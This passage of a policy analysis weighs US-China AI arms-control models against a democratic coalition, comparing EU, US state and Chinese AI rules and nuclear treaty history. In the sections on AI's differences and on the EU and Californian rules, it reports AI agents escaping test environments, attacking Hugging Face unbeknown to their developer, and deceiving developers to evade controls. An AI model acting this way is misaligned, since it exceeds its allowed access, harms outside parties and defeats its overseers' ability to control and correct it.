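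Verification can change the result. Suppose each side has a chance p of catching the other's cheating in time, and both go back to racing if cheating is caught. A cheater then gets 2 with probability p and 9 otherwise, which averages 9 - 7p. Restraint yields 6, so it is at least as good as cheating if 9 - 7p is at most 6, which requires a chance of detection of at least 3/7, or about 43%.

The threshold rises with the prize. If a secret lead in AI could bring a decisive advantage, undetected cheating might be worth 20. The cheater's average is then 20 - 18p, and p must reach 14/18, about 78%. Other changes lower the threshold:

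| Assumption | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3/7, or 43% |
| Undetected cheating is worth 20 | 14/18, or 78% |
| Racing is worth 0, because accidents are more likely | 3/9, or 33% |
| A detected cheater also loses 5 through outside sanctions | 3/12, or 25% |
| Undetected cheating is worth 20 and sanctions cost 5 | 14/23, or 61% |

The threshold stays below 100%, however large the prize, as long as both governments prefer mutual restraint to racing. If one of them expects to win the race and values racing at 7, it will not accept restraint at 6 under any inspection system. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that both sides in nuclear talks must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Arms control is possible in tense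 periods as well as calmer ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security publication.

The speed of detection matters as well as its likelihood. In the political scientist James Fearon's model of cooperation between states (Fearon, 1998, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*), a cheater is always caught, but only after a delay, and cooperation then ends for good. If the payoffs above are annual amounts and a government discounts the future by 10% a year, it gains nothing by cheating as long as the other side notices within about eight and a half years. With the prize of 20, the limit is two and a half years. A government that expects AI to transform everything soon may care much less about later years. At a discount rate of 50%, the limits fall to about twenty months and six months.

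Even these limits may be too generous for AI, because Fearon assumes that the cheater's advantage ends when the other side responds. A secretly trained model would still exist after the other side discovered it. Fearon notes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal can leave its opponents too weak to retaliate. If a lead in AI worked that way, the other side would have to detect the cheating before the cheater gained the lead.

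Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government catches 80% of cheating but acts on only half of what it catches, the effective p is 40%, slightly below the threshold in the original game. This is a reason to settle the response to a breach in advance.

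### What inspection gives away

Governments could in principle accept enough verification to make restraint worthwhile, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot explain this by itself, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. They argue that states resist inspections because inspectors also learn other things. For example, a visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may show how to attack the base.

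In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The first, the transparency requirement, is that the watching state must have a minimum chance of detecting a breach. This minimum rises if the other state could arm quickly or gain a great deal by arming. The second, the security requirement, limits how open the inspected state can be before the watching state learns enough to do better by attacking or building up its own forces. If the minimum chance of detection requires more openness than this limit allows, no level of inspection will support a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

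For example, suppose that each government in the race game will tolerate inspections intrusive enough to catch 60% of cheating, but no more intrusive than that. A deal is possible with the original payoffs, because inspections need to catch only 43% of cheating. With a prize of 20, they would need to catch 78%, so a deal is impossible even though both sides would still be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible without this conflict between transparency and security, however tempting it was to cheat. The watching state would see a breach at once and be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. In the meantime, both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race. The conflict disappears if a state can see enough with its own satellites and spies, because it then needs no inspectors.

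The evidence comes from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspections of sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces. Those inspections could also have shown the United States how to overthrow him, and American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons. The three arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented without the conflict over secrecy.

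Several features of AI make this conflict worse. Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to need closer inspection when it is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to a civilian product, and they cite cyber weapons as harder to monitor than warships. Developers train frontier models in data centres much like those that serve ordinary customers. An inspector checking that a training run stayed within agreed limits might need to see code and records that also revealed the developer's methods. A rival could put a better training method to use within weeks, whereas it could not copy a missile just by looking at it.

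Arms control is also difficult because governments want the civilian benefits of the technology they are trying to limit. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. The dilemma is acute for frontier AI because a limit on training could hold back drug research and office software as well as weapons.

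Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that would help. First, an independent monitor could report only whether a state was complying, provided both sides trusted it to be impartial and keep their secrets. Second, better sensors could reduce the need for inspectors. Third, open societies are easier to watch from outside, which would normally make American compliance easier to check than Chinese. This difference is less clear in AI, because the US government can test China's open-weight models without asking Beijing. Neither government can do this with unreleased models from the other side's companies.

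### Hard bargaining and easy promises

Governments also have to choose which agreement to enforce. In Fearon's model, two states can implement either of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out, hoping the other will give way, and while they wait both are worse off than they would be under either deal.

Scholars before Fearon had argued that cooperation is easier when states care about the future, because a cheater then has more to lose. Fearon accepts this but adds that a state which expects an agreement to last also has more reason to hold out for better terms. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the model's slowest outcome, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. At a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives an 18% chance. The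 result depends partly on the model allowing just two deals. Fearon says theory gives no clear answer about delay if states can propose compromises.

In the model, the state that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer and tends to get the terms it wants. A negotiation can stall because both sides think they are that state. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. An American official who trusts the US lead in chips could reason the same way today, and so could a Chinese official who expects the gap to close. Lopsided terms would not solve this, because the side with the worse deal has more reason to cheat later.

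Fearon also predicts that governments that think they cannot monitor a deal may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. Governments may therefore sign a vague AI declaration because they have not solved the verification problem, so signing one does not show that they have solved it.

A good record of compliance can mislead in a similar way. The international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They attributed most breaches to unclear texts, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and transparency as remedies.

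Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which promises to make. They give the example of a school board member who counts the wrong notes played by two orchestras, one of which has had its rehearsals cut by 75%. She finds equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments likewise avoid treaties they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. The more important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

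Treaties that demand more need stronger punishment for cheating. In an example with tariffs that start at 100%, Downs and colleagues calculate that a 5% cut will hold if each breach brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut larger than 37.19%. These numbers depend on their assumptions, but the pattern arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get larger. Downs and colleagues also find that most post-war arms agreements changed the signatories' plans very little, and that trade rules gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding. They admit that some deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War had little enforcement, but they doubt that these are typical, because the Soviet system was changing completely.

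Fearon only partly accepts that weak enforcement kept the superpowers from valuable agreements. If it had, he argues, their leaders should have been trying hard to improve enforcement. In the 1950s, leading American officials instead preferred to hold out. On either account, the US and China could comply perfectly with an agreement that had no effect on AI safety. To judge whether such an agreement had replaced binding rules, we would need to know what developers did differently because of it.

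### Penalties for staying outside

A coalition has the opposite problem, because the countries and companies it most needs to influence may never consent to its rules. The economist William Nordhaus analysed this problem for climate change (2015, *Climate Clubs*). Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, so each has reason to leave the cutting to others. In a simple model with identical countries and no penalties for outsiders, Nordhaus finds that only coalitions of two or three are stable. Larger coalitions agree to deeper cuts, so a country saves more by leaving and still benefits from the cuts the others make. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth as high as it should be.

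Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a small tariff on everything they import from non-members. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out while every other region joined. Its extra emissions would do about $16 billion of damage to other countries, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the harm. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract high participation as long as the carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton.

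Two features of the penalty matter for AI. It works through trade, so it can hurt a country that does not care about emissions. It also benefits the members that impose it, since a small tariff tends to raise a large importer's income, so they have little reason to back down. Existing trade law is an obstacle, and Nordhaus would amend it to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) presents a version designed to fit World Trade Organization rules, with lower penalties for poorer countries with low emissions.

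Companies often decide for themselves whether to comply with an AI coalition's rules. Suppose complying costs a developer 10, including tests, audits and delayed releases. If leaving the coalition's market would lose it 35 in profit, it complies, because leaving would cost 25 more than complying. If it earns only 2 there, it leaves, because complying would cost 8 more than leaving.

The same arithmetic shows why countries might act together. If the profit of 35 comes from five countries, each worth 7, a developer would leave any one country rather than pay 10 to meet its rules. If all five adopt the same rules, the developer pays the 10 once and keeps the 35. Five different sets of rules could raise the cost to 50, and the developer might then leave all five countries.

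A ban on sales does little to a developer that earns only 2 from them. Nordhaus found a similar weakness in tariffs based only on the carbon content of imports. They barely affect American power stations, for example, because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. Broader penalties have more force. If the developer would also lose access to chips worth 12 to it, refusing would cost it 14, more than complying would, provided that passing the tests guaranteed it the chips.

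The coalition also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose its members would lose 20 without the developer's model, while allowing it in untested would cause expected harm of 15. The coalition would then prefer to give in, and a developer that knew this could refuse even with 35 at stake. This is a version of Leicht's objection to middle-power leverage. The objection is weaker if other developers comply, because users can then switch to their models. If this reduces the loss from exclusion to 5, the threat becomes believable.

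### Where AI differs, and who has to act

The arms-control models treat a breach as a decision, but a government whose developer loses control of an AI model might break an agreement it fully intended to keep. In July, OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Punishment cannot deter an accident, although it can give governments and companies a reason to take more care. For accidental breaches, the remedies that Chayes and Chayes recommend, such as technical help and consultation, may be more useful than threats. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring may miss cheating but never produces a false alarm, and they note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common.

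The climate model fits AI poorly in another respect. Nordhaus treats each ton of carbon as equally harmful, so a club that covers most emissions prevents most of the damage it targets. But a single uncontrolled AI model could do more harm than all the tested ones together. A coalition could win over nine out of ten developers and still fail if the tenth published a dangerous open-weight model.

The main difference between the two arrangements is that a US-China agreement gives governments a reason to restrain their developers, while a coalition's market rules give developers a reason to comply whatever their own governments do. The developer with 35 at stake would obey the coalition even if Washington had signed nothing or had withdrawn from an agreement. The developer with 2 at stake would not, but a fine of more than 8 from its own government could change that. If that developer is Chinese,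 the coalition needs Beijing to impose the fine, and Beijing's willingness to keep doing so depends on the race game.

A coalition could also make a US-China agreement easier to keep. In the original game, deterring cheating requires a 43% chance of detection. Outside sanctions worth 5 lower that to 25%, but only if a breach triggers them. Unconditional chip controls could reduce the gain from cheating. If they lowered the prize from 9 to 7, a 20% chance of detection would be enough, provided that China still valued the agreement at 6 with the controls in place.

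## Comparison of texts: what AI rules in the United States, China and Europe require

Whether a US-China agreement would have any depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, depends on what the law already requires of developers. American and Chinese documents describe many of the same dangers, often in similar terms, but the duties they impose on companies have much less in common. The US federal government imposes hardly any duties.

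### Where American and Chinese documents agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents in their original languages to find subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. The researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards, company papers and two Chinese proposals for an AI law. They read the texts line by line and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method involved. Two authors then independently graded the overlap between the countries on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

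| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); external audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
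| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Overlap was weak on both liability and disclosure, which is discouraging because they are two of the main ways a law constrains a company. The two methods with strong overlap would place very little burden on a developer.

Rules that receive a moderate grade can still differ greatly. President Biden's executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Chinese regulations require companies to file algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Both are forms of registration, but the American rule alone might cover a model that designs proteins for a few laboratories, and the Chinese rule alone might cover a small news recommender.

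The United States and China differ similarly in how they treat dangerous capabilities. The Biden order called for an assessment of how much AI adds to a would-be weapon maker's abilities beyond what the internet already offers. A Chinese state-linked think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the topic under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A test for forbidden content may miss a model that helps a chemist who asks a series of innocent-looking questions. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft.

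The grades also don't measure legal force, and two documents can define a risk in nearly the same way when only one of them is binding. The main American text on transparency and reliability is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary, as The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out. China's rules on transparency include regulations on recommendation algorithms that companies must obey.

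Much of the American evidence is now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from the Biden order, which has since been revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out state laws, which now contain most of the binding American rules on frontier models, and they report no statistical measure of how consistently the researchers tagged the passages. Their results are best read as a list of possible subjects for talks, and they warn that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

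### The rules side by side

The following table compares the main binding rules as they stood in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | California, 1 January 2026; New York, 1 January 2027 | 15 August 2023 |
| Whom they bind | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties for the most capable models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, chiefly those with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
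| Testing before release | Evaluations and adversarial tests of the most capable models; no official approval | A published safety framework and risk assessments; no prescribed tests | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion |
| Outside evaluators | Expected under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Developers must disclose how far they used them | No continuing role |
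| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Mainly through general cybersecurity rules |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |

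None of these rules makes every frontier model pass an agreed test of dangerous capabilities before release, the requirement that the more ambitious advocates of both arrangements want. China's filing system comes closest to a licence, but its tests mostly cover content.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act already does part of what a coalition of democracies would do. It binds companies in 27 countries and any foreign developer that wants to sell a model there. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address large-scale harms, including cyberattacks, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The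 Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Act requires developers of these models to run evaluations and adversarial tests, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. According to the Arabic news site Arab 48, developers of open-weight models have the same duties if their models carry systemic risk. This matters for Chinese companies because most of their models are open. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

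A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The Code is more detailed than the Act. For example, it calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI took twelve days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to learn that its model was involved.

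The Act requires developers of very capable models to evaluate them, and its preamble allows the evaluations to be internal or external. Under the Code, developers are expected to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, has said the Act obliges these developers to use outside experts, but this overstates the duty.

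Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Act sets higher maximum fines for prohibited uses than for releasing a frontier model without proper safety tests. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

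So far the Commission has mainly asked questions, and it calls technical dialogue with companies its first choice of tool. It sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, so the Commission can at least use the Act to question both American and Chinese developers.

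The summer's breaches are a harder test. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

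It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Several lawyers therefore think an escape from a test environment falls outside the Act. A Commission official disagrees, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and argues that the Act applies once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official's reading makes sense, since an attack on a company's live systems hardly looks like a laboratory test. But no court has ruled on it, and the companies have good reason to contest it if the Commission tries to fine them.

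By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. In late November it was still gathering information, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter that urged EU leaders to use every step from evaluations to fines and market removal. Its signatories also complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes expert staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

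### American states and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers more of what happens inside the laboratory than China's service rules do. But it sets no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. A company largely complies by following its own published framework and describing the results honestly.

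California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most events that count as a "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, did not meet the definition.

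New York's RAISE Act follows the Californian model, but with a shorter reporting deadline and a new supervisory office inside the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. The fines in California and New York are small for the largest companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of $20 billion in annual revenue, so the laws probably influence these companies more through publicity and the threat of litigation than through fines.

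California may soon go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for state baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Congress could also override state rules with a stricter or weaker federal statute.

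The main federal text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump described it as an accord to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The promise of an external auditor goes beyond what California requires, but no law penalises a company that appoints a lenient auditor or none at all. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company for deception if it lied to customers about its safeguards, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself deception.

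The accord is therefore a weak basis for a US-China agreement. Washington could tell Beijing that the leading American companies had promised audits, but it could not guarantee that the audits would continue, because the companies can stop having them and the government cannot penalize them for it.

### China's binding measures and its guidance

China's Interim Measures for generative AI base a company's duties on the service it provides. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who spoke to The Indian Express, says the key question is whether the company provides generative AI to the public in mainland China. If it does, some services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch. The provider must then control illegal content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Officials may inspect the training data, how it was labelled, and the algorithms. The Measures refer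 to other laws for penalties, such as those on cybersecurity and data. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order changes and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

This gives the Chinese government an identifiable company to hold responsible and a moment at which to impose conditions. It works less well for a model that no one offers as a service. The Measures do not cover a developer that uses a new model only inside its own laboratory, however capable the model is. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Chinese law is therefore least certain about open-weight models, which Chinese companies use to reach the rest of the world.

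The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes much closer to the concerns of American safety researchers. Technical Committee 260, the cybersecurity standards body that wrote the 2024 safety standard, also wrote the Framework. It covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. In the documents they collected in 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that evade human control. Chinese experts have evidently moved closer to the American view since then.

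But the Framework is guidance. A developer breaks no law by ignoring it, and it gives outside evaluators no legal right to enter a laboratory. The same committee issued a guide to the secure use of AI agents in July 2026 and put a second guide, on developing them, out for consultation in September. Neither is a mandatory national standard. China could make such texts binding later, and its regulators may put informal pressure on companies in the meantime, which a comparison of legal texts cannot measure. On paper, though, it would be a mistake for American negotiators to cite the Framework as a Chinese commitment, or for Chinese negotiators to cite the White House accord as an American one.

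Neither Chinese law nor American federal law provides for the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes. If the two governments wanted outside evaluators in both countries' laboratories, both would have to create new legal authority for them.

### The Council of Europe's convention

Democracies have also written an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's members drafted the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States. The Council adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe. Newsbeast lists the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the signatories. China did not help draft the treaty and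 has not signed it.

The convention requires states to adopt legislation or other measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures can vary with the severity and likelihood of the harm. The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties directly or deal with the risks in some other way. This flexibility helped make the text acceptable to countries with different legal systems, but it means two members can treat the same developer quite differently.

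Three exemptions limit the convention's use for frontier safety. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention sets no tests for dangerous capabilities, no thresholds and no fines for developers.

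Signing the convention does not yet bind a state to carry it out. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It is uncertain whether it was in force by December 2026. The European Parliament approved the EU's participation by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but member state governments still had to give final approval in the EU Council, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. When North Macedonia signed, its government was about to begin the legal review that precedes ratification, according to the Macedonian outlet Meta.mk. The United States has signed but not ratified. Even if the convention is in force, it is a human rights treaty and does not substitute for a frontier safety law.

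### Foundations for either arrangement

A US-China agreement could start with subjects that already worry officials in both countries. Zhao thinks the most practical ones are incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping advanced models away from non-state groups. They would leave ordinary product safety, such as reliability, to technical standards bodies, where companies from both countries have a commercial reason to agree.

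China could turn an agreement into duties for companies by adapting its existing security assessment, as MacCarthy suggests, but it would have to extend the assessment to models that companies do not offer to the public. The United States has no comparable national procedure, and an agreement that relied on SB 53 would depend on a state law that the federal government does not administer.

Incidents during testing are perhaps the best subject for a new US-China reporting rule. European lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them, California's definition probably misses many of them, and China's Interim Measures do not apply until a service reaches the public. Requiring developers in both countries to report every escape from a test environment would go beyond existing law without limiting what anyone may build. It would still depend on developers noticing the escapes and on each government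 telling the other about embarrassing incidents at its own companies.

The European Union is the only coalition of democracies with binding rules on frontier models. Its 27 members share a law, a regulator and a market, but few of the leading developers are based there, and no other large democracy has agreed to apply the same rules or help enforce them. California and New York also have binding laws, but these impose considerably lighter duties, and neither state can make treaties with the EU.

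Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027 that includes prompt incident reports and independent checks on how developers manage risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so this would not be a coalition of democracies, and Burnham has not said what would happen to a developer that refused. The EU is also renewing its push for a global pact. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that officials in Brussels see a better chance of agreement since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, though Ursula von der Leyen expects it to take time.

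## Historical cases: arms control between rivals

No American or Chinese law gives either government access to the other's AI laboratories, so an agreement would have to create that access or do without it. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same choice over nuclear weapons and made different decisions in different treaties. The table lists the agreements most relevant to AI.

| Agreement | Time to negotiate | What it covered | Status in December 2026 |
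|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Just over a year; signed eight months after the Cuban missile crisis | A direct line between the leaders; no limits on weapons | Still in use |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Eight years | Nuclear tests everywhere except underground | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | More than five years | The spread of nuclear weapons to new states | In force |
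| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two and a half years | Missile launchers; defences against missiles | SALT I expired in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Under four years | All biological weapons | In force, without inspections |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Six years, with a long break | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019 |
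| New START, 2010 | About a year | Long-range nuclear weapons | Expired in February 2026 |
| Obama-Xi undertaking, 2015 | A few weeks | Hacking to steal commercial secrets | Never formally ended; Washington accuses China of breaking it |

### The hotline and the test ban

In 1958, Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how badly the two leaders needed fast communication. They chose a teletype over a telephone because they feared that mistranslations and emotional outbursts on a voice line could make a crisis worse.

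The hotline needed no verification, since either side could tell whether it worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* credits it with preventing a possible misunderstanding during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States used it to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. Simon and Simon are more critical, concluding that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating and worked less well when ordinary diplomacy could not keep up with its speed. Neither leader used it in the three weeks before that war, while Egypt expelled UN troops and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israel, but they exchanged 19 messages in six days once fighting began. Similarly, an AI incident channel could probably help a government explain a sudden event, but it probably would not settle the dispute behind it.

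The test ban took much longer. Public alarm about radioactive fallout prompted the talks, especially after an American hydrogen bomb exploded in March 1954 with almost twice the predicted force and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Negotiations began in 1955, and the main obstacle throughout was detecting secret underground tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a network of at least 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, and accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site to tell an explosion from an earthquake. New American data then showed that telling the two apart was harder than the experts had thought, so the United States wanted more inspections.

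The two sides argued for years about how many inspection visits to allow each year. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets would consider two or three. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded anything above three as spying. His objection illustrates the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The remaining gap of four or five visits a year was enough to block a full ban.

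One dispute from these talks is relevant to the oral understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy to accept Dean's "offer" of two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, and his aide confirmed this, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower figure for months.

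The negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect explosions in the air, in space and under water with its own instruments, so neither had to admit inspectors. After eight years of argument, they finished the treaty in ten days in July 1963. It also banned peaceful nuclear explosions in those places, because without further controls nobody could reliably distinguish them from weapons tests. The two governments dealt with a dual-use technology by giving up part of its civilian use, which would be a far greater sacrifice with AI.

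Both countries largely kept the treaty, although some underground tests leaked radioactivity across borders. It greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, because the Pentagon began preparing a series of larger underground tests the month it was signed, and most of the world's nuclear tests took place after 1963. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. An AI agreement that covered only released models, which outsiders can examine, could similarly give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous work inside the laboratory.

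In an earlier attempt, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty or any agreed checks, and the pause lasted nearly three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. Rivals can evidently keep to a voluntary pause for some time, but the side that secretly prepares to end it gains a head start.

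### Counting missiles from space

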